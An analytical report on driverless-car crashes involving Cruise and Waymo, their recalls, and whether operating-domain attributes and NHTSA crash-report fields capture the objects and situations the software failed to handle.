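Cruise's most serious crash happened in San Francisco at about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023. A Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 m).

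Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis of the crash by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, along with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The law firm's report dealt mainly with who knew what and what Cruise told regulators (Koopman, 2024). Stanford CIS (2024), a research centre on internet law, noted that the technical analysis was heavily redacted and that Exponent was known for working with defendants. Exponent acknowledged that it relied on Cruise's data and could not guarantee their accuracy. Still, several of its findings are unfavourable to Cruise, which makes them easier to believe.

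The Cruise car and the Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light, with the Cruise car on the right. They set off when it turned green. The pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. Exponent measured the times below from the moment the Cruise car touched her.

| Seconds | Cruise car's speed | What happened |
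|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −1.17 | 17.9 mph | She separated from the Nissan after tumbling over its bonnet and roof |
| −0.78 | 18.4 mph | She landed face down in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.3 | About 19 mph | The software classified her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 mph | The software detected that something occupied the space ahead, and began to brake and steer right |
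| 0 | 18.6 mph | The front bumper touched her; the software judged it a side impact |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stopped for less than 0.1 seconds |
| 1.83 | Rising, to at most 7.7 mph | The car moved forward to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | Not published | The software detected a mismatch in wheel rotation and ordered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car came to rest |

Cruise wrote in its recall report that the car had "braked aggressively" before the impact. The braking slowed the car by only half a mile per hour before contact, according to Exponent's figures.

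### Whether the car could have stopped in time

Before the Nissan hit her, the Cruise software had detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. But when the software planned the car's route, it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide, or that the collision might push either of them into the car's lane. Exponent named this as a contributing factor.

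Exponent also concluded that the car might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first collision. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that the software could have prevented contact by requesting full braking as late as 0.78 seconds beforehand. The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline. From the speeds in the table, the Cruise car was then about 23 m from where it later struck her, and at 0.5 g it could have stopped in 6.3 m. The redacted pages may explain the more cautious conclusion, but on the published figures, a car that braked promptly for a collision in the next lane would have stopped well short of her.

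Exponent's comparison with a human driver is more convincing. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. A driver would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but would have had only 2.9 in the Cruise car's position. But software can react much faster, so matching a human driver was a modest standard.

### Why the car moved again

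The dragging was a separate failure. After a collision, Cruise's software either stopped the car at once or pulled it over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe it seemed. The software located the impact using the object's most recent tracked position.

The pedestrian was lying close to the front of the car, where the lidar sensors used to track her could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore located her beside the car and classified the collision as a side impact, so it directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane.

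The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, but it moved again because Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software did not classify the position as a place to stop. Exponent called the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact the root cause of the movement, and the map error a contributing factor. If the map had been correct, the car would presumably have stayed where it was despite misjudging the impact.

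The error in this decision was about position. Changing labels, which had been central to the Tempe crash, did not affect the decision. The software classified the pedestrian only intermittently in the last seconds before impact, but when it chose its response, it treated everything that was not a vehicle or other large object as a vulnerable person.

Another sensor, a wide-angle camera on the left, had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but never classified or tracked them. At 3.8 seconds, traction control registered her body's resistance to the car's motion. The car eventually stopped because one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and the software treated this as a vehicle fault. Exponent thought an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have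 driven on without investigating.

ISO relies on fallback manoeuvres such as pulling over when a vehicle meets something its ODD does not cover. In San Francisco, pulling over caused further harm because it also depended on recognising where a person was.

### The Cruise recall and the end of the fleet

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the defect as a tendency to pull over after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. The remedy was an update to the collision-detection software, which Cruise said would have kept the car still on 2 October. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless fleet before returning those cars to service.

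Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this defect once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The recall covered 950 systems. If each car drove 50,000 miles a year, the fleet would have such a collision between once every two and a half months and once every two years.

An ODD would have been little help here. A city taxi's ODD has to include pedestrians and city streets, and the taxonomy does not distinguish a person standing from one lying down. A ban on night driving would have kept the car off the road at 9:29 p.m., but Exponent did not find that darkness had caused the mistake about the impact, and its account of the hidden body would apply equally at noon. The lane edge is a partial exception, since lanes and road edges are standard entries, but Cruise's map already had this kind of information and the value was wrong.

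California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later. The lawyers found that Cruise staff had played or tried to play the full video for regulators but had not pointed out what it showed.

NHTSA had opened a defect investigation, PE23-018, into how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians. Cruise identified 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, five of which involved collisions, three with injuries. In all five, the car had tried to avoid the person. The agency closed the case in January 2025, citing the recall and the fact that Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads.

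### Two cars, one towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes a pickup being towed backwards, with its front wheels at the rear and turned to one side. Because of the turned wheels, the pickup travelled at a constant angle instead of swinging into line behind the tow truck as a trailer would. The tow truck was improperly driving straight along a shared turning lane in the middle of the road, and part of the pickup stuck out into the lane on the right, where the Waymo cars were.

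The sensors had apparently detected the pickup. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) attributes the collisions to a wrong prediction of the pickup's motion, caused by the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles, but does not specify what the software predicted. It may have predicted that the pickup would straighten out behind the truck and leave the lane, or that it would travel in the direction it was pointing. In the first case, the mistake would resemble Cruise's, since both systems would have predicted that the back part of a joined pair would follow the front.

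Waymo called the configuration exceptionally rare, and it probably was. Both cars met the same towed pickup, so the second collision adds little evidence about how often such a combination appears. It does suggest that the failure was close to certain in this configuration, since the two cars came up behind the pickup separately and both hit it. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas a second human driver might well notice what the first had missed.

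Waymo began installing a fix on 20 December and had updated every car by 12 January 2024. Its service continued throughout, and the company did not report any temporary limit on where or when the cars could drive. Such a limit would probably not have worked, because a tow truck can appear on any street. The taxonomy covers a pickup and a tow truck as traffic, but has no entry for one vehicle towing another, or for a vehicle's angle to its direction of travel. As with Williston, the list therefore contained only something much broader than the deciding factor.

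### A utility pole in an alley

In May 2024, a Waymo car hit a pole on the right side of an alley in Phoenix at 8 mph, according to the *NHTSA SGO crash report* that Waymo had to file under NHTSA's standing order on such crashes. The crash report gives the time as 11:47 a.m., and the recall report gives the date as 21 May.

The empty car was on its way to collect a passenger. The Robot Report described wooden poles lining both sides of the alley, at road level rather than on a kerb, and yellow stripes marking the path for vehicles. The car hit one of the poles as it pulled over. At 8 mph it could have stopped in 1.3 m by braking at 0.5 g, so neither speed nor daylight explains the collision.

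In Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the company explained that a collision could occur when all of the following were true:

- the pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map had no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface;
- the perception system gave the pole a low damage score;
- the pole was in the car's intended path, for example during a pullover;
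- there was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

Waymo did not define the damage score. It is presumably an estimate of how much harm a collision with an object would do, so that a car need not brake hard for a plastic bag or a small branch. The software must have detected the pole to give it a score, but it misjudged what the pole was, or at least how solid it was.

On most streets, the map would have hidden this weakness. Poles usually stand behind a kerb, and a car that treats the kerb as a hard edge never comes close enough for the score to matter. In the alley, the poles stood on the same surface as the car, and only paint separated them from the traffic. Because the map had no hard edge there, the car depended entirely on perception to avoid them.

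Waymo updated its software to respond better to poles and similar permanent objects, and revised its map to include a hard road edge between such objects and the drivable surface. All affected cars had both changes by 6 June, 16 days after the collision.

An ODD writer had a better chance of anticipating this crash than the ones with the bus and the pickup truck, because road edge is a standard attribute. Anyone who considered edges marked only by paint might have asked what could be standing on or just beyond the line. Excluding roads without a kerb or barrier would have kept the car out of the alley. It would also have ruled out some passenger pickups and shortcuts, which might have been acceptable for a few weeks while Waymo corrected the map. But the exclusion would not have fixed the deciding factor, the low score for a solid pole, which could have mattered just as much anywhere else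 the map lacked a road edge.

### Chains and gates

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Waymo on 13 May 2024, eight days before the pole collision, citing collisions with "stationary and semi-stationary objects such as gates and chains". The agency listed seven events between December 2022 and April 2024. Waymo then reported nine more, the last on 11 December 2024, for a total of 16 in about two years, none of which injured anyone.

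Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes the collisions to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded to the detection. These cases could include late detection, wrong classification and poor decisions, but the report does not give the number of each.

Chains are hard to detect. In an invented example, a lidar sends out horizontal rows of laser pulses 0.2° apart. At 30 m the rows are about 10 cm apart, so a chain 3 cm thick can hang between two of them and return no signal. At least one row is sure to hit the chain only when it is within about 8.6 m. A car travelling at 15 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 0.5 g needs 7.9 m of that distance to stop. A real chain sags, so it crosses several rows and returns some points from further away, but they are scattered and may vanish from one scan to the next. A filter meant to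 remove dust and drizzle may remove these points too.

A gate is large enough to detect, but it may be open in the morning and closed in the evening. If the map shows a driveway through the gateway, it indicates a clear route even when the gate is closed, and the software must let sensor data overrule it. How far such conflicts between map and sensor data contributed to Waymo's collisions is unknown.

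Waymo said it had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement when NHTSA began its evaluation. The company released the main software update on 7 November 2024, and all its cars had it by 26 December. Waymo claimed this version significantly reduced the likelihood of such collisions. The last reported collision took place during the rollout, and Waymo did not say whether that car already had the update. The recall followed in May 2025, more than four months after the last car received the new software.

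ISO's division between fixed scenery and moving road users suits gates poorly, because a gate stays in one place but opens and closes. Where a list has an entry for controlled entrances, that entry would cover a car park's powered gate and give testers a reason to approach the gate while it is closed. They would be less likely to think of a chain that a shopkeeper hangs across a driveway at night. If most of the collisions happened on private land, Waymo could have prevented many by keeping its cars on public roads, but passengers would then have had to walk to the street. The filing does not give the locations, so the benefit of this limit cannot be calculated.

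### Which remedies changed the declared limits

Cruise and Waymo remedied all five defects by changing how the software treated an object or an impact. The pole recall also changed the map, adding hard edges that alter where a car can drive within an alley, but the alleys stayed in service. As the companies described them, none of these remedies removed a type of road, a kind of weather or a time of day from the declared operating domain.

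Some of Waymo's later recalls did, and they are a useful comparison even though the official accounts do not attribute them to a failure to recognise an object.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says that the company used weather-related controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars out of conditions where fast roads were more likely to be flooded. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report.

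Waymo took a similar step in November 2026, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped using freeways throughout the US while it worked on a remedy. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a less reliable source, counts eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of these incidents.

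The table compares these recalls with the earlier ones. It also includes two other recalls, concerning school buses and police hand signals, that Waymo fixed with software alone. The numbers come from the companies' filings, except those for November 2026, which come from Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

| Filed | Object or situation | Systems or vehicles | Remedy | Declared limits changed? |
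|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Articulated bus | 300 | Software | No |
| November 2023 | Pedestrian on the ground after an impact | 950 | Software | No, though Cruise had paused the whole driverless fleet |
| February 2024 | Pickup towed at an angle | 444 | Software | No |
| June 2024 | Pole without a mapped road edge | 672 | Software and map | No |
| May 2025 | Chains and gates | 1,212 | Software | No |
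| December 2025 | Stopped school bus | 3,067 | Software | No |
| May 2026 | Flooded fast road | 3,791 | Temporary restrictions | Yes, by weather and location |
| November 2026 | Closed motorway lanes | 4,488 | No motorway driving for now | Yes, by road type |
| November 2026 | Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | Software | None reported |

Waymo restricted where its cars could drive when the hazard was tied to a condition it could check in advance. It could use a weather forecast and a map to keep cars away from roads likely to flood, and a map alone to keep them off motorways, but it had no similar way to predict encounters with tow trucks. The restrictions were also quick to impose. The one on flooded roads took effect within the day, whereas the software fix for the towed pickup took nine days to begin reaching the cars.

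In the school-bus recall, too, a software release introduced a problem though the streets had not changed. Cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights sometimes drove on before the lights went off. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this to a release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted the behaviour of others on the road. The software could treat the car as blocking the bus and move it out of the way. It detected the bus and responded to it, but misjudged whether the car needed to move. Waymo reported 12 citations and no collisions.

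The remedy may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA announced an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the known incidents had happened after the company said it had updated the fleet, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

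The hand-signal recall more closely resembles the recognition failures. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo car stopped for an officer, lost sight of the officer behind crossing traffic, and then moved forward into another vehicle. The Straits Times also reports that an obstruction had temporarily hidden the officer. If the press accounts are right, Waymo's software did not retain an instruction from someone it could no longer detect, which is almost the reverse of the Cruise bus crash, where the software relied too much on an assumption about something it could no longer detect. A designer who corrects the Cruise error by making the software discard hidden objects sooner risks causing the Waymo error.

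### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

A list of recalls does not show how often the cars drive without trouble. In February 2024, Waymo wrote that its cars had driven over 10 million miles without a human driver and completed over 1 million passenger trips. It said its research had found that they had significantly lower rates of police-reported and injury-causing crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operated. In November 2026, The Straits Times reported Waymo's claim that its technology outperforms statistically comparable human benchmarks and drastically reduces injury-causing crashes. Neither statement gives a percentage, so readers cannot judge the size of the claimed advantage from them.

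Comparing the cars with human drivers in the same cities is fairer than Tesla's comparison, which mixed motorway miles with other driving. The fairer comparison is still the company's own research. A good comparison also has to match the streets and hours within each city and count crashes the same way for both groups, since people leave many minor crashes unreported and a driverless fleet must report them.

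The claim can be true even though the cars hit poles and chains that most people would avoid, because a system can prevent many of the crashes that people cause through speeding, drunk driving or distraction while adding a few strange ones. The Waymo collisions with the pickup, the pole and the barriers injured nobody, so they would not affect a comparison of injuries.

A good average also does not rule out a rare and serious failure. If a fleet has driven N miles without a particular kind of crash, one can be 95% confident only that the rate of such crashes is below about 3 ÷ N per mile. After 10 million miles without one, the rate could still be as high as one every 3.3 million miles. Cruise estimated that its dragging defect would recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company would need to drive about 300 million miles without a given failure to show that it happens less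 than once every 100 million miles.

Rare encounters become more frequent as the fleet grows. Waymo's recall over the towed pickup covered 444 systems, and its recalls of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles. If each car drives as far as before, an encounter that the fleet once had every ten years now happens about once a year. NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a more serious collision than any other Waymo collision described here, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. Neither agency is known to have published a finding on the cause.

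## Would any operating-domain attribute have flagged these crashes?

In most of these cases, someone writing an ODD from the standard lists would have found a broad category, such as pedestrians or junctions, but nothing pointing to the feature the software could not handle. The exceptions are cases involving stationary vehicles, lane markings, fog or dust, which the lists do include.

In the table, "allowed" means the software let drivers use the system there, regardless of what the manual advised. Evidence is strong if it comes from the vehicle's own records, good or fair if tests, design documents or partial data support it, and weak if it is based on how the scene looked or on a vague account. "Company" means the maker described the error without publishing the data.

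| Case | Inside the declared limits? | Deciding factor (evidence) | Nearest attribute | Would a restriction have stood in? | Official cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Disputed; allowed | Lorry side-on and crossing (good) | Junctions | Yes: limited-access roads only | Lorry driver's failure to yield; car driver's inattention |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Outside; allowed | Lorry crossing (fair) | Junctions | Yes: same limit | As at Williston, plus Tesla's failure to limit use and NHTSA's failure to develop a check |
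| Warrenton, 2023 | Probably outside; allowed | Lorry crossing (weak) | Junctions | Yes: same limit | No formal finding known |
| Tempe, 2018 | Inside | Person pushing a bicycle, whose label kept changing (strong for the label, weaker for the bicycle) | Agent type | Only a ban on night testing, though the flaw also existed by day | Operator's failure to monitor |
| Culver City, 2018 | Inside by road type; manual warned of stopped vehicles | Stationary fire engine, revealed late (fair) | Stationary vehicles; special vehicles | No | Driver's inattention and overreliance; Autopilot's design |
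| Other emergency-vehicle crashes, 2018 to 2022 | Inside by road type | Stationary vehicle (fair) | Stationary vehicles; special vehicles | No | Weak driver engagement |
| San Antonio, 2024 | Inside | Stationary car, at a speed where cruise control ignored it (good) | Stationary vehicles; speed | Partly: lower top speed | Driver's distraction |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Inside | Same (strong) | Stationary vehicles; speed | Partly: lower top speed | Driver's impairment and distraction |
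| Mountain View, 2018 | Outside, as worded; allowed | Worn lane line, then an undetected crash attenuator (fair) | Lane marking | Possibly: hands on the wheel before motorway divides | Steering error from system limitations; driver's failure to respond |
| Full Self-Driving in poor visibility | Unclear; allowed | Glare or dust (fair) | Particulates; position of the sun | Only if the car could measure visibility in time | Inquiry open |
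| Cruise and the bus, 2023 | Inside | Hidden front section of an articulated bus (company) | Agent type | Yes, by giving up busy streets | Prediction error |
| Cruise and the pedestrian, 2023 | Inside | Person lying low against the car (good) | Agent type | No | Wrong manoeuvre after a collision |
| Waymo and the pickup, 2023 | Inside | Pickup towed at an angle (company) | Agent type | No | Prediction error |
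| Waymo and the pole, 2024 | Inside | Pole with a low damage score and no mapped edge (company) | Road edge | Partly: no roads without a kerb | Low score and missing map edge |
| Waymo, chains and gates, 2022 to 2024 | Inside | Thin or movable barriers (weak) | Controlled entrances, on some lists | Perhaps: public roads only | Detection or response error |

In six of the 15 rows, the British list includes the factor or something close to it. Four of those six involve stationary vehicles, which no maker could exclude from a motorway. The other two involve lane markings and visibility, which were difficult to measure in time. For the remaining nine rows, the list has only a broader attribute. Three of those nine involve crossing lorries, and they are the only rows in which the maker could have prevented the crash by enforcing a simple limit it had more or less stated already.

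### What the objects had in common

Some objects had a shape, or were seen from an angle, that the software had not learned to recognise. The side of the Williston trailer is the best-supported example, since NHTSA found that the camera's classifications were based on images of vehicles from behind. Elaine Herzberg and her bicycle are probably another example, although the darkness may also have contributed. More training images can help, but engineers have to realise which ones are missing.

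With other objects, the software was wrong about how the parts fitted together or how the whole object would move. Cruise's software predicted that the back of a bus would follow a front section that the car's sensors could no longer detect. More images of buses would have helped little, because the software had already labelled the bus correctly. Waymo's software mispredicted the path of a pickup that travelled at an angle to the truck towing it.

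Designers had also chosen to discount certain objects. Ford's cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles above a set speed, and Tesla had not designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic or crash attenuators. Waymo's pole is a borderline case, because the company designed the damage score but presumably did not intend the mistake in it. Ford did not need to foresee a dark Honda stopped on Interstate 10 to tell owners that cruise control ignored stopped cars at 75 mph. Limits like these are the easiest to write down because the engineers' documents record them before any crash.

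### Why these proportions are not rates

Nine of the table's 15 rows (60%) involve something missing from the lists, but the share among all automated-driving crashes may differ because the rows are not a random sample. The NTSB picks a few crashes that it expects to learn from, NHTSA opens a case when it notices a cluster, and companies file recalls when they find a fault they can describe. Each of these is more likely when a crash involves an unusual object. The table also includes the lane-marking and visibility cases because they contrast with the others.

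Suppose 20 of 1,000 crashes involve a strange object, and investigators publish reports on 10 of those 20 but only 10 of the other 980. Half the published reports would then concern strange objects, although only 2% of the crashes involved one.

The Williston crash was not typical of Autopilot crashes at the time. NHTSA (2017) reviewed other crashes in which an airbag deployed while Autopilot was on or within 15 seconds of Autopilot turning on or off. A little over half happened on highways, where vehicles cut in, cut out or slowed suddenly. Most of the incidents left less than three seconds to react, compared with at least seven at Williston. Some happened in places or weather that any ODD would list, including city traffic, slip roads, roadworks and heavy rain.

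There are also far more crashes than investigations. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 reports about automated driving systems to 2,450 distinct crashes between 2021 and 2026. The reports do not include the distance each fleet drove, so they cannot be used to calculate a crash rate. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, warn against ranking companies by such counts, because a fleet that drives further or in harder places has more chances to crash.

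Calculating crash rates requires mileage data, which few companies publish. Jang cites a July 2026 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study that had this data for Waymo. It found that the company's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas and years. The overall result is good, but it does not show which conditions or objects caused Waymo's remaining crashes.

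### Statistical evidence on light, weather and place

Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, provide the best-known evidence that listed conditions matter. They matched each of 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles on the same type of road. The matched crashes were at the same location where possible. Otherwise, for junctions and city streets, they were within five miles. Abdel-Aty and Ding also controlled for the day of the week and the time of day. They then used a regression to estimate which recorded features were more common in the automated crash than in the five crashes matched to it.

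| Recorded feature | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55 to 10.79 |
| Turning | 1.99 | 1.42 to 2.78 |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32 to 0.66 |
| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20 to 0.58 |
| Travelling straight ahead | 0.30 | 0.18 to 0.50 |
| Running off the road | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

An odds ratio of 5.25 means that, within the matched groups, a crash at dawn or dusk had 5.25 times the odds of being the automated one. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that sensors adapt poorly to changing light, long shadows and reflections. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but they did not examine sensor data. Illumination is a standard operating-domain attribute.

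The study compares crashes with other crashes, so its ratios also depend on where and when the vehicles drive. If people do 5% of their driving in rain and a test fleet does 1.7%, the odds ratio for rain will be about 0.33, almost exactly the published figure, even if rain is equally dangerous for both groups. Abdel-Aty and Ding credit the low figure partly to radar, which works well in rain, but companies would produce the same result by keeping test cars off the road in heavy rain. In that case the low ratio would reflect ODD restrictions and be little evidence of how well the sensors work.

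The figure for dawn and dusk has other weaknesses. Only 3.5% of the automated crashes in the paper's wider data happened at dawn or dusk, against 4.9% of the human ones, which is the opposite pattern. However, the wider data include Level 2 cars, which the matched comparison leaves out. If the 548 matched crashes had the same share, about 19 of them happened at dawn or dusk. Controlling for the time of day should also have matched most automated crashes with human crashes in similar light. The estimate therefore depends on the groups where the light differed, perhaps because the sun sets at different hours in summer and winter.

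Some of the 548 vehicles may not have been driving themselves. In the wider data, when a Level 4 vehicle ran into the back of a human-driven one, a person was driving the Level 4 vehicle 72% of the time. The only California cases Abdel-Aty and Ding mention removing from the matched set are those where the type of road was hard to establish. The result for dawn and dusk is a good reason to test systems in low sun, but it does not show that automated cars are five times as dangerous at those times.

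Weather seems to matter more for driver assistance (Level 2) than for Level 4. Rain was present in 11% of all automated crashes in the wider data and 5% of human-driven ones. Abdel-Aty and Ding report that the figure for Level 2 was 13.65% higher than for Level 4. If they mean percentage points, about 18% of Level 2 crashes happened in rain, compared with 4% or 5% of Level 4 crashes. On the same reading, about 9% of Level 2 crashes involved roadworks or earlier traffic incidents, compared with 1.4% of Level 4 crashes and 1.3% of human-driven ones.

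Part of this gap comes from geography, because the Level 2 reports cover the whole country, while the human crashes come from California, which is drier than most states. But NHTSA's Tesla investigation supports the direction of the gap, since 31% of the Autopilot crashes the agency categorised involved a loss of grip. *Analysis of safety risks in mixed driving of manual and automatic vehicles* (2025) also summarises an earlier study, which found that automated test vehicles adapted poorly to low light, awkward bends and gradients, and complex traffic.

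Jang's newer comparison covers crash types but not light or weather. It uses driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 and a national sample of police-recorded crashes. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, between 0.23 and 0.46 times their share of human-driven crashes, depending on which crashes Jang counted as serious enough to report. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was between 0.19 and 0.56.

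Jang considers the result for turning not directly comparable with that of Abdel-Aty and Ding, which it seems to contradict. Jang looked at one kind of turning crash and included only driverless operation, while Abdel-Aty and Ding counted any turn the vehicle was making.

Single-vehicle collisions with fixed objects, such as the poles and chains that Waymo's cars hit, account for much of the recall reports, but they make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. One reason may be that other drivers so often hit driverless cars from behind, which adds to the total number of crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that automated vehicles hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

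Driverless companies control location more tightly than any other attribute, and crash counts differ greatly between cities. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) links 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 to the city and software version, and estimates the distance driven in each city. The rates below are each city's crash count divided by its estimated distance.

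| City | Crashes | Estimated million miles | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.9 |
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 7.0 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.2 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.2 |

The real differences are probably smaller. The paper divided recent mileage between the cities by each one's share of all Waymo's driverless miles up to December 2025. This probably gives too many recent miles to Phoenix, which has had the service longest, and too few to Austin, a newer market. The counts also include crashes that other drivers caused. The city still seems to matter, but cities differ in speeds, road layouts, weather and local driving habits, and the counts cannot separate these factors.

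### What NHTSA's crash reports record

Most of this research uses crash data collected under an NHTSA standing order. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, requires a company to report a crash within five days if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital, a collision with a vulnerable road user such as a cyclist, or an airbag deployment.

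For automated driving systems, a crash also counts if any vehicle needs towing afterward. Less serious crashes involving these systems go into a monthly report if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the automated vehicle struck something or was the only vehicle involved.

The amendment removed towing as a trigger for Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The driver in the Culver City crash reported no injuries, so a company would now have to report a crash like that one only if an airbag deployed. For driverless cars, the new rules still cover collisions with poles and chains but drop many minor crashes in which another driver hit the car. Collisions with objects will therefore make up a larger share of the newer data even if the cars drive as before. Lin and colleagues give the same warning about changes in reporting rules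 generally.

The amendment also shortened the form, deleting entries that a notice in the Federal Register describes as not safety critical. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the fields of the earlier form, some of which may be missing from newer files. The earlier form recorded the type of road, its surface, roadworks, missing or degraded lane markings, the speed limit, light and weather. It also recorded what the vehicle hit, how the other road user had been moving, and which parts of the vehicles made contact.

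Most of those fields correspond to ODD attributes. The next table shows how a company might have filled in the earlier form for some of the crashes compared here, several of which happened before the order existed.

| Crash | Closest entries on the form | What the entries leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Heavy truck; making left turn; daylight; clear | That the camera's training images showed vehicles from behind |
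| Tempe | Pedestrian or cyclist; crossing roadway; dark, lighted | That she was pushing the bicycle |
| Culver City | First responder vehicle; stopped or parked; traffic incident | How late the fire engine came into view |
| Mountain View | Other fixed object; missing or degraded markings | Which line the software followed |
| Crash in low sun | Dawn or dusk, or daylight; clear | Glare |
| Cruise and the bus | Bus; stopped | The joint and the hidden front section |
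| Waymo and the pickup | Pickup truck; proceeding straight | That a truck was towing it at an angle |

For Williston, the form would have been more useful than the ODD taxonomy. Because it records the other vehicle's movement and the points of contact, an analyst could search for crashes in which a car hit the side of a lorry that was turning left, and might have noticed that Delray Beach and Warrenton repeated the pattern. The form would have been less useful for Tempe, because whoever filled it in would have had to choose between pedestrian and cyclist, and neither choice shows that someone was walking with a bicycle.

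Computer analysis cannot recover details the form leaves out. *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4* (2025) applied clustering and association-rule mining to 2,703 records from this database, each with 137 fields. Clustering groups records with similar entries, and association-rule mining finds entries that often occur together. Neither method can identify a towed pickup if every record lists only "pickup truck".

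The missing details could still appear in the narrative, a free-text account that the company writes. But the company may claim that the narrative is confidential, along with the system version and its answer on whether the vehicle was within its ODD. NHTSA allows such claims only for these three fields, which are the ones that would help most in a comparison like this. The agency does not have to accept the claims.

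Published narratives leave out even basic facts. Jang used a language model to classify, from the narratives alone, which crashes a reasonable person would report to the police, and compared the results with the rest of the form. Of 112 crashes with an airbag deployment, the model classified 20 as ones a reasonable person would not report, because the narrative did not mention the airbag. In 26 crashes, the contact points showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such from the narrative in only seven. Narratives that often omit an airbag deployment are unlikely to explain reliably what the software failed to recognise. Readers can therefore identify a deciding factor from these reports only if it matches a field on the form or the company volunteers it.

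### Objection: objects belong to detection, not to the operating domain

Many specialists would say that the nine rows are not evidence against ODDs, because recognising a side-on lorry is a matter for object and event detection and response (OEDR), or for the search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448, rather than for the ODD. NHTSA also treated the ODD and OEDR separately when it compared Autopilot with other makers' systems.

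This puts the information in the right place, but it means that someone who has only the ODD, such as a buyer or a city council, cannot tell what the system can handle inside it. ISO 21448 fills part of that gap. The standard dates from 2022, so Tesla could not have followed it before Williston, but its method can be applied to what engineers knew in 2016.

| Step in the analysis | What an engineer could have written |
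|---|---|
| Intended function | Steer within the lane and hold a set speed, slowing for vehicles ahead, while the driver supervises |
| Scenario | Divided highway with side roads, up to 90 mph; a lorry turns left across the lane |
| Triggering condition | The lorry is side-on and moves across the car's path |
| Insufficiency of specification | Nothing requires the car to brake for crossing traffic |
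| Performance insufficiency | The camera relies on rear views; the radar is designed for vehicles travelling the same way |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car holds its speed towards the trailer |
| Foreseeable misuse | The driver looks away for several seconds |
| Possible measures | Detect crossing vehicles, restrict the system to roads without them, or monitor the driver better |

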